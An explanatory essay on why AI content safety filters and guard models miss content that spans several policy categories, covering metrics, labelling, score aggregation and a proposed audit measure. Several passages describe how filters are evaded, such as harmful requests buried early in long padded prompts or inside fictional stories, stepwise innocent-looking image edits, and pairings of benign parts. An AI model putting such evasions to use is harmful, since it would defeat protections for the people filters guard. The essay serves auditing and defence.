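# Why safety filters fail at intersections of policy categories and how to audit them

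## Policy categories, safety filters and three kinds of intersection

A safety filter is a classifier that decides whether a user's prompt or an AI system's output breaks a written policy. Companies use filters on chatbots and image generators, and social platforms run similar software on users' posts. Policy writers divide the rules into policy categories, each covering one kind of prohibited content, such as harassment, privacy violation or self-harm. Developers usually score the filter one category at a time.

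A single message can both threaten someone and reveal where they live. Two harmless photographs can suggest something nasty when someone posts them side by side. A filter can also recognise hate speech well in one dialect and badly in another. In all of these cases, a filter could score well on each category and still fail on a particular combination. Whether filters fail this way is an empirical question, and there is a fairly good reason to expect them to catch messages that break two rules at once.

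### Before the model and after it

A filter can check the user's prompt or the model's reply, as Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) describe in *SalamahBench*, a safety benchmark for Arabic language models. If an input filter finds a violation in the prompt, the prompt never reaches the model. An output filter can wait for the whole reply, or it can check the reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and intervene before the reply is finished. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a free service for developers that returns its scores only once the full reply exists, even when the model streams the reply to the user.

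Some filters are themselves language models, called guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard series. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper that introduced the series, says a builder first needs a taxonomy of risks, which supplies the classifier's classes, and guidelines that separate acceptable from unacceptable content within each class. The guard model takes the guidelines and the conversation as input and generates either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories.

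*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Llama Guard that handles images as well as text. Its thirteen categories, based on a hazard list from MLCommons, a nonprofit that publishes AI benchmarks, are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections. The text-only Llama Guard 3 8B has fourteen, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), and the last is code interpreter abuse, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*. Google's ShieldGemma has four (sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment). There is no standard set, so the same message can fall into different categories depending on the filter.

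### Scores, thresholds and the decision to block

Many filters score each category before deciding whether to flag it. OpenAI's service gives each of thirteen categories a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more confidence that the content belongs in the category. The filter flags a category when its score reaches a threshold. In OpenAI's example, a single frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not flag, so the threshold for graphic violence must be above 0.38.

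There is also an overall flag, which OpenAI's reference documentation defines as "Whether any of the below categories are flagged". This is the union rule, under which one flagged category is enough to set the overall flag. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block, so a developer can set stricter or looser cutoffs. A lower cutoff catches more violations but also blocks more innocent messages.

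### Counting the errors

Testers measure how well a filter works by having people label items as violating or permitted, then comparing those labels with the filter's output. Here are invented counts for 1,000 messages.

| | Filter blocks it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message breaks the policy | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Message is permitted | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Recall is the share of violating messages that the filter catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the rest, 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted messages that the filter blocks by mistake, 18 out of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of blocked messages that really were violations, 80 out of 98, or about 82%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

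F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With these counts it comes to about 0.81. The highest possible value is 1.

Recall means little without the false-positive rate, since a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall. Chi and colleagues had several models classify prompts that combine text and an image. GPT-4o mini flagged 94% of the harmful prompts but also 68% of the harmless ones. Some of these false positives were refusals to classify the prompt, which the researchers counted as "unsafe". Llama Guard 3 Vision caught only 62% of the harmful prompts, but its false-positive rate was 5% and its F1 score was higher, at 0.73 against 0.64. It did far better on replies than on prompts, with 92% recall and a false-positive rate under 2%. Chi and colleagues attribute this gap to ambiguity in the prompts. If a user sends a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this",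 the right classification depends on which object the user means, and the reply usually makes that clear.

Precision, and F1 with it, also depends on how common violations are. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages broke the policy, and the filter's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, it would catch 8 violations and block about 20 permitted messages. Its precision would drop from 82% to under 30%. This affects any comparison between common and rare kinds of violation, including comparisons between a combination and its parts, because the combination is usually rarer.

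*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses two common ways to average scores across categories. Macro F1 is the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, so a rare category counts as much as a frequent one. Micro F1 adds up the correct and incorrect labels across all categories and computes a single F1 from the totals, which gives frequent categories more weight. Both treat every category as a separate yes-or-no question, so neither shows whether half the privacy violations in a test set occur inside threatening messages or none do. A table of scores by category has the same limitation. Llama Guard 3 Vision has an F1 of 0.995 on indiscriminate weapons, 0.847 on privacy and 0.698 on child exploitation. These scores show which categories are weak, but not how the filter handles an item that belongs to two of them.

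### Three kinds of intersection

People who say that filters fail "at the intersection" of categories can mean quite different things, and each calls for its own test.

**Overlap** is content that violates two or more policy categories at once. Suppose a message gives a woman's home address and threatens to post it publicly unless she deletes a bad review. The message is both harassment and a privacy violation, and either alone would break the rules. More than a third of the unsafe items in the benchmark that Mo and colleagues built fall into several categories.

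Whether an item counts as an overlap depends on the policy as well as the content, so a tester has to choose a policy before counting overlaps. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes the MLCommons safety benchmark, gives a home address as an example of private information and places threats and intimidation under nonviolent crimes. Under those definitions, the message about the review violates two categories, neither of them named harassment. OpenAI's moderation categories include harassment, with a subcategory for threats, but no privacy category, so this filter isn't built to detect the exposed address.

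**A harmful combination of permitted parts** is content that the policy prohibits only when the parts appear together. For example, a picture of a puppy in a bath and a picture of a bottle of bleach are each permitted, but posted together they suggest washing the puppy in bleach. MLCommons puts animal abuse like this under violent crimes, but no one could detect it from either picture alone.

Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, study this situation with sets of images. They define a safe image as one that complies with community guidelines when viewed on its own, and they look for toxicity that comes from combining such images. The parts can also be an image and a sentence. One test item in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) is a request to reward a patient puppy with the snack beside its front paw. In the unsafe version of the photograph, the snack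 is a bunch of grapes, which are poisonous to dogs. The request is worded the same way in both versions, so a filter that reads only the words must give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them.

The parts can also arrive one after another. In *UniSAFE*, a safety benchmark for models that both read and produce images, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out that a user can turn a harmless picture into a harmful one through a series of edits that each look innocent. They write that filters checking one medium or one step at a time often miss this.

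Test items for this kind of intersection are easy to get wrong because one of the parts tends to be harmful by itself. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses a "text-only reader test", in which someone who reads the question without seeing the image should find nothing wrong with it. One of its examples of a failed item pairs an image of a street full of security cameras with a question whose wording is already evasive. A filter could catch this item from the wording alone, so catching it doesn't show that the filter can combine the image and the question.

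**A category crossed with another attribute** is the last kind of intersection. The content needs to break only one rule, and the other attribute might be the group an insult targets or the dialect it is written in. All the items that share a particular combination, such as hate speech in Moroccan Arabic, form a cell, as do all the messages that are both harassment and privacy violations. An average can hide poor recall in a single cell. For example, suppose that 90 of the 100 violating messages in the table are in Modern Standard Arabic and 10 are in Moroccan Arabic, and that the filter catches 76 of the 90 and 4 of the 10. Overall recall is still 80%, but it is 84% for the standard language and 40% for the dialect.

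Abdelnasser and colleagues designed SalamahBench to expose failures that averages hide. They rendered 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties, keeping the intended harm the same. For each model, they measured how much the average rate of unsafe replies shifted between the standard language and a dialect, and then how far each harm category departed from that average shift. If a model got 2 points worse overall in a dialect and 9 points worse on privacy, the privacy category would deviate by 7 points. They found that aggregate scores can conceal such divergence. The study's main subject is the safety of the models' replies, as judged by guard models, so it does not directly measure how well a filter blocks prompts, but averaging can hide a weak category in a filter's results in the same way.

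### Why overlap is a puzzle

A filter can fail on permitted parts because a classifier that looks at each part separately detects no violation. It can fail on a dialect cell if the training data contained little of that dialect. Failures on overlap are harder to explain. Under the union rule, the filter flags the message with the address and the threat if either the harassment score or the privacy score crosses its threshold, so one would naively expect such messages to be easier to catch than messages that break a single rule.

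The claim that filters miss conjunctions needs both a mechanism and a measurement to support it. A filter that follows the union rule lets an overlapping item through only when every relevant score stays below its threshold, so the mixture would have to lower scores that would otherwise have been high enough. The figures that developers normally publish are not enough to measure this.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports lower scores for two categories that combine harms, but this does not establish that combinations are harder for the filter. Each category's score summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds, with 1 as the best value. Harassment gets 0.832, while harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, which has its own category, gets 0.637. Hate gets 0.790 and threatening hate 0.711. The score tends to be lower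 for rarer categories, for the same reason that precision fell in the example above. More importantly, it measures whether the filter assigns the specific label. A threatening message that sets off only the plain harassment flag lowers the score for the threatening category, even though the overall flag is on.

What would show the problem is the excess miss rate: the miss rate on an overlap cell minus the lower of the miss rates on comparable items that violate only one of its categories. For two categories A and B,

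excess miss rate = miss rate(A and B) − min[miss rate(A only), miss rate(B only)]

A "miss" here means the filter let the item through. If it blocked the message about the review as harassment and overlooked the privacy violation, it got a label wrong but did not miss the message.

Suppose a filter misses 20% of messages that are only harassment and 30% of messages that are only privacy violations. If it misses 12% of the messages that are both, the excess is −8 percentage points, and the second violation has helped detection, as expected under the union rule. If it misses 35% of them, the excess is +15 points. The lower of the two single-category rates is the right baseline because, if the harassment classifier worked as well on the mixed messages as on pure harassment, the filter would miss at most 20% of them even if the privacy classifier never fired. A positive excess therefore means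 that the added violation came with worse detection.

The main difficulty is finding comparable messages. Overlapping messages that testers collect from real traffic may be longer than single-category ones, more blatant, or more often in another language, and any of these differences could change the miss rate even if the combination of categories has no effect. The cleanest comparison would use three versions of the same message, with the threat alone, the address alone, and both. Small samples also make the excess look larger than it is, because the lower of two noisy estimates tends to fall below the true lower value.

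The measure does not work for the puppy and the bleach because neither picture alone is a violation, so there is no single-category miss rate to subtract. A tester could instead compare the pair with a picture that shows the same harm openly. For a dialect or target group, the natural comparison is the same category in other dialects or groups.

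## How taxonomies and single labels lose combinations

To calculate an excess miss rate, a tester needs labels that show which messages break two rules, and many datasets lack them. The message that exposes a reviewer's address and threatens her can easily be labeled as only harassment or only a privacy violation, which leaves the other violation unrecorded. This affects training as well as testing, because filters learn from the same kind of labels. Some combinations are lost earlier, when developers turn policy documents into rules.

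### Splitting policies into rules

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *POLY-GUARD*, a test set also known as GuardSet-X, from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including social media, finance, law and education. It has over 400 risk categories, 1,000 rules and 100,000 items. They used language models, mainly GPT-4o, to extract the rules. In the first pass, the model lists every prohibited action it finds in a document. In the second pass, it splits each rule that contains several "safety ideas or conditions" into atomic rules, each covering a single action or concern. It also merges overlapping rules and sorts the results into categories such as harassment, hate speech and privacy violations.

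With such a fine-grained list, testers can trace a failure to a particular rule and compare a filter's performance across domains. Llama Guard 4, for example, caught 60% of the violating items for online communities such as Reddit and Discord, but only 3% of those based on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

Whether splitting a rule changes what it prohibits depends on how its parts are joined. "Do not post threats or home addresses" can be split without changing its meaning, because a post breaks the original exactly when it breaks at least one of the two new rules. Splitting "Do not post a person's name together with a photo of their house" produces a ban on names and a ban on photos of houses, which is far too broad. If someone notices this and deletes both bans, the original prohibition is lost.

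The loss is milder when each part of a combination already breaks a rule. Splitting "do not threaten people while revealing their address" into a rule on threats and a rule on addresses leaves the same messages prohibited. But neither rule describes the combination, so a tester who works down the list won't write an example of it.

As a safeguard, Kang and colleagues told the model to split a rule only until it "cannot be split further without losing meaning", and to omit no safety concept. A model that follows this instruction should leave the rule about names and houses whole. But the same prompt also requires one concern per rule and no compound statements, so the model has to choose which instruction to apply. For the finance documents, the researchers extracted rules from two pages at a time, so the model might never receive a rule together with a limiting condition from a later page.

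The method of writing test items probably loses more combinations. Kang and colleagues gave a language model with few safety restrictions one rule at a time and asked for ten examples that violate it. They then had a model edit each example slightly to produce a harmless counterpart. An example may also break a second rule, but its label comes from the rule used to generate it. A dataset built this way can be very large and still contain no examples written to break two rules together.

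### Naming some combinations and merging others

Policy writers can preserve a combination by giving it its own category. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's original moderation taxonomy, which had five broad categories and several subcategories for more severe content. Two of the subcategories are intersections: sexual content involving minors (now called "sexual/minors") and hateful content that also threatens or calls for violence (now called "hate/threatening").

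A named category gives developers a reason to look for examples, which are hard to find for rare combinations. Only 0.017% of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled contained hateful threats, so they would have needed to label nearly 600,000 random prompts to find 100. Instead they used active learning, in which their current model picked out likely violations and uncertain cases for people to label. For rare kinds of content, this found up to 22 times as many violations as random sampling. They also generated synthetic examples where real ones remained scarce.

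Targeted training data can teach a classifier to recognize a combination. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 synthetic sentences that applied the same negative descriptions to demographic groups and to random objects, such as a black blanket. The filter's precision-recall score for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. They believe the contrast taught the model that neither the negative word nor the name of the group is hateful by itself. This combination falls within one category, but the result suggests that classifiers can learn combinations when the training data contain both the combination and its separate parts.

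Naming every combination becomes impractical as the number of categories grows. Thirteen categories, the number in Llama Guard 3 Vision, form 78 pairs and 286 triples. Developers name the few combinations they already consider serious, and even those can be merged into broader categories when they report results. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two guard models that classify content under whatever policy a developer supplies. For OpenAI's standard test, the report combines hate, hateful threats, threatening harassment and extremist propaganda into a single "hate" score, which is a perfect 1.000 for the larger model. For a harder test, it reports them separately, and the same model scores 0.872 on non-violent hate, 0.828 on hateful threats and 0.767 on threatening harassment. The model doesn't always score lower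 on combinations with violence. It scores 0.792 on violent illicit content and 0.674 on non-violent illicit content. All of these scores measure how often the model avoids unsafe replies when people chat with it, a use OpenAI advises against, so they don't measure how well it filters content.

Some developers merge categories instead. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues reduced the twelve MLCommons hazards to seven categories for filters small enough to run on ordinary processors. They did this partly because some hazards had too little public training data and partly because some have similar features. They merged hate with defamation, and violent crimes with weapons. A post that defames a named person with ethnic slurs now counts as one violation, so a search for overlaps would not find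 it.

Merging doesn't necessarily make the filter more likely to miss that post, and pooling the examples might even help. The evidence is thin. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) trained guard models on the same examples with two lists of categories. The coarser list had twelve core categories and put everything else under "other", while the finer list also named nine narrower categories. The finer list gave slightly better safe-or-unsafe decisions, with an average F1 of 0.803 against 0.787. When the researchers added examples of a chatbot refusing harmful requests, the coarser list came out slightly ahead, at 0.813 against 0.808.

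A taxonomy can also force annotators to choose between two labels that both fit. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had separate categories for illicit acts and for harmful advice, which included advice on causing other kinds of harm. Every model they tested, from 4 million to 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of only about 0.20 on harmful advice on the full benchmark. The models mostly called these items safe or labelled them as illicit acts. The researchers concluded that this kind of advice behaves like a modifier of an act and shouldn't have its own category. They recommend filing advice on committing an act under the act itself.

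### One label for several violations

Even with a good taxonomy, annotators may record only one violation per message. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) relabelled public datasets to study this problem. They made three benchmarks, two of prompts (Q-A-MLL and H-X-MLL) and one of models' replies (R-A-MLL), which all use the same fifteen categories, including "none of the above". Each of the 88,762 training items has one label, for the most salient category. For the validation and test items, ten annotators marked every category they thought applied, and the researchers kept the labels that won a majority.

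Kou and colleagues report 24,034 positive labels on 15,063 validation and test items, or about 1.6 per item. Their breakdown by dataset adds up to only 10,000 items, which would make the average 2.4. Either way, allowing only one label per item would omit many of these labels. One prompt is an insulting demand for a chief executive's phone number and home address, which the annotators marked as both a privacy violation and hateful or violent content. Some of the extra labels are debatable, such as marking a plain request for an actor's home address as hateful or violent. The sixteen annotators were all men from one country, and most were not native English speakers.

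Labels from another model can be even sparser. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 8B label about 97,000 prompts as training data for their small filters. Llama Guard can list several categories, but of the 25,997 unsafe labels in the data cleared for commercial use, only 13 had two. No other label in the training data had more than one category, and neither did any of the 6,361 items in their test set. Overlaps are far more common in the benchmark by Mo and colleagues. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but da Cruz Filho and colleagues also attribute the scarcity to the labelling model. They point out that their filters could not have learned from this data which categories occur together, and that learning this could not have raised the filters' scores on their benchmark.

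### What a missing label does to training

Suppose an annotator labels the message about the review as harassment and records nothing about the address. In ordinary training, a missing label counts as a "no". If the filter gives the message a privacy score of 0.9, the penalty under binary cross-entropy, a common loss function for this task, is −ln(1 − 0.9), or about 2.3. The penalty for a score of 0.1 is only about 0.1, so training pushes the score down. After many such examples, the filter learns to give low privacy scores to messages that contain threats, even when they expose an address.

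Giving each message exactly one label may cause filters to fail where categories overlap. With enough data, an idealised filter's score for a category approaches the share of similar messages that have that label, so the scores across all categories add up to about 1. When annotators divide between categories on messages that fit more than one, the score is split too, and whether the filter lets such a message through depends on how they divide.

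If annotators always choose harassment for such messages, the harassment score will be close to 1. The filter still blocks the message and loses only the privacy label. If they choose harassment half the time and privacy half the time, both scores will be near 0.5, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 could either block the message or let it through. With three equally conspicuous violations, each score will be about 0.33. The filter would then let the message through under the union rule, even though it would block a message with any one of the three violations alone.

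A real filter won't match this calculation exactly. Lower thresholds would reduce the problem, and a separate safe-or-unsafe output would avoid it if the training data labeled the whole message as unsafe. But the calculation shows that incomplete labels could produce a positive excess miss rate even if each category's classifier worked well on messages with a single violation.

### What a missing label does to evaluation

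In a test set, a missing label can turn a correct prediction into an apparent error. Imagine 100 messages that each contain a threat and an exposed address. One filter identifies both violations in every message, and another identifies only the harassment. Their micro F1 scores depend on what the annotators wrote down:

| | Annotators recorded harassment only | Annotators recorded both violations |
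|---|---|---|
| Filter that identifies both | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Filter that identifies harassment only | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With incomplete labels, the better filter appears to have raised 100 false alarms about privacy, and the worse one gets a perfect score. A developer who relied on these scores would pick the filter that misses the second violation. The same problem arose on a smaller scale in the study by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, where filters with a separate output for each category assigned two or three categories in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts. With that test set, the extra categories could only be scored as mistakes.

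### Filling in the missing labels

Having annotators mark every category is expensive, so researchers have tried to infer the missing labels. In *Pseudo Labels for Single Positive Multi-Label Learning*, Arroyo (2023) trained a "teacher" network on images with one label each, then trained a "student" network as though the teacher's predictions were complete and correct. The student performed almost as well as a model trained on full labels. *Seeing Beyond the Obvious* (2026) deals with images where the one recorded label is the most salient.

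Kou and colleagues adapted the idea to harmful text:

1. A model gives every training item a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The training procedure pulls the scores of similar items together, so a message labelled only as harassment can pick up a higher privacy score from similar messages that annotators labelled as privacy violations.
2. The researchers convert the scores into yes-or-no pseudo-labels. They look up how common each category is in the fully labelled validation set and mark the same share of training items as positive, starting with the highest scores. If 20% of validation items violate privacy, the top 20% of training items get the privacy label.
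3. They count how often each pair of categories occurs together in the validation set and build a graph from the counts. A neural network uses this graph to produce the final classifier for each category, so that categories which often co-occur share information. It trains on the pseudo-labels.

The second and third steps depend on items with complete labels, so although the method reduces the need for full annotation, someone still has to record combinations in a few thousand messages.

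Kou and colleagues used mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks items that belong in a category above those that don't, averaged over categories. The maximum is 1. On Q-A-MLL, their method scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.30 and DeepSeek 0.22. Their method's lead over GPT-4o was smaller on the other two benchmarks, R-A-MLL (0.31 against 0.27) and H-X-MLL (0.21 against about 0.15).

I would not read much into the comparison with GPT-4o, which is an old model by now.

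GPT-4o had no training on this annotation scheme, and the researchers converted its answers to yes-or-no labels, which put it at a disadvantage on a measure that rewards fine-grained ranking. The ablation, which adds the steps one at a time, is more informative. On Q-A-MLL the score rose from 0.437 to 0.463 with the first step, to 0.483 with the second and to 0.503 with the third. Modelling co-occurrence added 0.020 on this benchmark and 0.015 on each of the other two. These gains are small and come from a single training run without error bars. The scores also measure how well items are ranked within categories, so they don't show whether the filter lets fewer overlapping messages through.

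The paper also offers a theorem that training on pseudo-labels gives an expected error no higher than training on single labels. The argument uses an "unreliability degree" ξ, the highest probability, over all items and categories, that a training label is wrong. An earlier result gives a number of training examples sufficient to keep the error below a chosen level, and this number shrinks as log(2 / (1 + ξ)) grows. For example, cutting ξ from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers this number by more than two-thirds.

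The proof then assumes that pseudo-labels are at least as reliable as treating every missing label as a "no", on the grounds that they draw on domain knowledge or auxiliary models, but this needs to be shown. Pseudo-labels can add violations that aren't there, which treating missing labels as negative never does. If the scoring model wrongly adds a hate label to every message that mentions a certain group, ξ could be close to 1. The last step also has a gap, because needing fewer examples for a guarantee doesn't imply a lower actual error. Given these gaps, the case for pseudo-labels rests on the experiments.

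### When annotators disagree

Using several annotators can recover a second violation only if the method of combining their answers keeps it. In the Aegis 2.0 dataset, which Ghosh and colleagues built at NVIDIA, each item has at least three annotations. Annotators could choose three or four categories where the text needed them, but they were also instructed to select the minimum set and avoid overlap where possible. Markov and colleagues likewise made their categories as mutually exclusive as they could, to reduce ambiguity. Both approaches make labels more consistent but risk leaving out real second violations.

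Ghosh and colleagues classified each item as safe or unsafe by a majority vote of the annotators. To show how the unsafe items divide among harms, they gave each a primary category, the one chosen by the most annotators, and broke ties at random. For chatbot replies, they also used a jury of three language models, deciding safety by majority vote and keeping every category that any of the models assigned.

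Suppose three annotators read the message about the review. One marks it as a threat, the second as a privacy violation, and the third as both a threat and harassment.

| Method of combining the answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on safety | Unsafe |
| Primary category | Threat |
| Majority vote on each category | Threat |
| Union of categories | Threat, privacy, harassment |

Only the union keeps the privacy violation, though it would also keep any category that one annotator chose by mistake. If each annotator had picked a different category, a majority vote on each category would have left the message with no category, even though they all agreed it was unsafe.

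Scoring can also hide combinations. When Ghosh and colleagues tested their model's category predictions on OpenAI's moderation dataset, they grouped related categories and counted a prediction as correct if it came from the right group. For hateful threats, the group contained both hate and threat, so a model that recognised only one of the two could still get full credit.

### When a missing label lets content through

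A filter that picks the wrong category or misses one can still block a message if it returns "unsafe" and the system blocks all unsafe content, so a poor category score is weak evidence of a high miss rate. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues' small generative model had a macro F1 of only about 0.50 for choosing categories on the main part of the benchmark, yet it blocked 71% of harmful prompts on the full benchmark, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. When it missed a violation, it usually called the prompt safe and seldom chose another category.

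Which category the model flags matters when a developer acts on only some categories. OpenAI's Guardrails software lets developers choose which moderation categories to check, and its sample configuration lists hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. If a message combines harassment with a threat of violence and the moderation model flags only the harassment, the message goes through because that configuration doesn't check for harassment.

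## How category scores become one decision to block

Even a developer who acts on every category has to turn several scores into a single decision. *Llama Guard*, a paper from Meta, compares its model with moderation services that score each category separately. For this comparison, it uses the highest category score as the score for the whole message, whichever category it came from. If all categories have the same threshold, this is the union rule, since the highest score reaches the threshold exactly when at least one score does.

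### When both detectors miss

Suppose a harassment detector and a privacy detector each miss 10% of the messages that contain both a threat and a home address. Under the union rule, a message gets through only if both detectors miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the messages. If they never miss the same message, nothing gets through, and if they always miss the same ones, 10% do. In general, for miss rates a and b,

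max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(a, b)

So a developer can't tell from the separate miss rates how well the two detectors work together. *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) gives a similar example with labels in place of detectors. Two labels each apply to an item with probability 0.9. The probability that neither applies is 0.01 if the labels are independent, but 0.10 if the same random error removes both.

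The detectors in a safety filter probably miss many of the same messages, because they usually share one model and read the same text. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) found in *GLiGuard* that their small guard model missed some harmful requests placed inside elaborate fictional stories. A story could disguise a threat and an address equally well. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Reconstructed* that several guard models did much worse when the harmful part came early in a long prompt padded with harmless text. This weakness could also affect every category at once. The joint miss rate in the example is therefore likely to be well above 1%.

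The excess miss rate also depends on how often the detectors miss the same messages. If each of two detectors misses 10% of single-violation messages but 40% of mixed ones, the filter misses 16% of mixed messages when the detectors' errors are independent, an excess of 6 percentage points, and 40% when their errors are identical, an excess of 30 points.

The union rule also accumulates false alarms. If thirteen detectors each flag 1% of permitted messages by mistake, the filter blocks between 1% and 13% of permitted messages, and about 12% if the errors are independent.

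### What an average can hide

Failure on messages that violate two categories may barely lower a category's overall recall. Suppose a test set has 10,000 items that violate category A, and 200 of them also violate category B. If the filter catches none of those 200 but 97% of the other 9,800 (9,506 items), its recall for category A is 9,506 / 10,000 = 95.06%. An intersection that makes up 2% of a category can't lower the category's recall by more than 2 percentage points.

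The problem may show up in the smaller category's recall. If B has only 1,000 test items, including the same 200, and the filter catches 97% of the other 800, recall for B is 77.6%. A developer would notice that, but couldn't tell from recall alone that most of the misses are in the overlap. If B also has 10,000 items, recall is 95.06% for both categories and neither looks suspicious.

### Two scores below the threshold

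A filter can also let a message through when its detectors are working as intended. Suppose it gives a message a 0.4 probability of harassment and a 0.4 probability of a privacy violation, and that both probabilities are accurate. With a threshold of 0.5, neither category flags the message. But the probability that it breaks at least one rule could be anywhere in this range:

max(p_A, p_B) ≤ P(at least one violation) ≤ min(1, p_A + p_B)

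If two violations each have a probability of 0.4, the probability of at least one ranges from 0.4, if they always occur together, to 0.8, if they never do. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. Taking the highest category score always gives the bottom of the range, so the filter acts as though the probability were 0.4.

The top of the range applies when a message almost certainly breaks some rule but it's unclear which. "I know where you park" could be a threat or a hint that the writer has someone's private details. If the filter splits its confidence between the two readings, it may let the message through even though both break the policy.

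A developer could instead combine the scores as though the violations were independent, using 1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B), with another factor for each additional category. This gives 0.64 for the example. But small scores add up. Thirteen categories at 0.05 each combine to 0.49, so a filter that scores harmless messages slightly too high in every category would block a lot of them.

Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, propose a more elaborate way to combine scores. They argue that existing guardrails, including OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard, treat categories independently and overlook how they relate. Their system starts with a probability for each category and one for "unsafe", then adjusts the "unsafe" probability using logical rules such as "self-harm implies unsafe". Each rule has a weight. The system goes through every combination of true and false for the categories and for "unsafe",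 and gives each one a value:

value = probability of the combination, treating the scores as independent × e^(total weight of the rules it satisfies)

The final probability is the total value of the combinations in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total value of all combinations.

Suppose two categories each score 0.4, the initial "unsafe" score is also 0.4, and there are two rules, each with a weight of 1, under which each category implies "unsafe". A combination breaks a rule if the category is true and "unsafe" is false, and each broken rule divides the combination's value by e, or about 2.72. Relative to combinations that satisfy both rules, the "unsafe" combinations have a total value of 0.4 and the others have 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2.72)², or about 0.335. The final probability of "unsafe" is 0.4 / 0.735, or about 0.54. If one category scored 0 instead, the probability would be 0.47,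 so the second weak signal pushes the message over the threshold. In Kang and Li's example, an unsafe prompt goes from 0.48 to 0.63 or 0.65, depending on the version of the system.

The number of combinations doubles with each added category. Thirteen categories plus "unsafe" give 16,384 combinations, so one version of R²-Guard groups related categories and works through the groups in turn. Kang and Li report that R²-Guard beat Llama Guard by 30.2% on ToxicChat, a benchmark of user conversations with AI, but this comparison doesn't isolate prompts with several violations.

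### Scores that have to add up to one

Some classifiers make the categories compete. A softmax output converts raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_A = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + e^(s_safe))

Suppose a message gets raw scores of 1.5 for harassment, 1.5 for privacy and 0 for safe. The probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Neither harm category reaches 0.5, so a filter that applies the union rule to them lets the message through, even though its estimated probability that the message is unsafe is 90%.

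Without the address, the raw score for privacy becomes very low and the other raw scores stay the same. The harassment score after softmax rises to 0.82, and the filter blocks the message. Adding the address therefore lowers the harassment score from 0.82 to 0.45, even though the evidence of harassment is just as strong. A model that recognises both violations well can have a positive excess miss rate for this reason. Incomplete labels can split a score in a similar way, but a softmax output does so even when the labels are complete.

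The developer can easily avoid this problem by blocking whenever 1 − p_safe, which is 0.90 here, is high enough. Another option is to give each category its own sigmoid output, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which depends only on that category's raw score s. Harassment and privacy would then both score 0.82.

### Predicting labels and deciding to block

In all of these examples, the filter predicts something about a set of labels, and the best prediction depends on how one counts mistakes. Dembczyński and colleagues worked out much of the theory, which applies to labels of any kind, and discuss several ways to build a multi-label classifier.

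Binary relevance trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label. A filter with independent category outputs does much the same, even if the outputs share a network.

Label powerset treats every combination of labels as its own class, so "harassment and privacy" is a different class from "harassment". With thirteen categories, there are 2^13 = 8,192 combinations, including the empty one. Most implementations can predict only the combinations that annotators recorded in the training data.

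A classifier chain predicts the labels in order, and each classifier uses the earlier labels as extra inputs. For three labels and a text x,

P(A, B, C | x) = P(A | x) × P(B | A, x) × P(C | A, B, x)

Checking every combination takes too long when there are many labels, so the usual shortcut is to pick the more likely answer for each label in turn. This is fast but doesn't always find the most probable combination. The order of the labels doesn't matter in theory, but it does in practice because each order produces different classifiers.

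Two common ways to count mistakes are Hamming loss, the share of labels that are wrong, and exact-match loss, which is 1 if any label is wrong and 0 otherwise. To minimise Hamming loss, a classifier should predict every label whose own probability is above 0.5, which requires only the separate probabilities. Minimising exact-match loss means predicting the most probable combination of labels, which requires information about how the labels depend on each other.

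Thresholding each category separately can predict a combination of violations that never occurs. For example, suppose every message violates exactly two of three categories, and each pair is equally likely. Each category then has a 2/3 probability of being violated, so applying a threshold of 1/2 to each one predicts that a message violates all three.

| Prediction | Expected Hamming loss | Expected exact-match loss |
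|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 110 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

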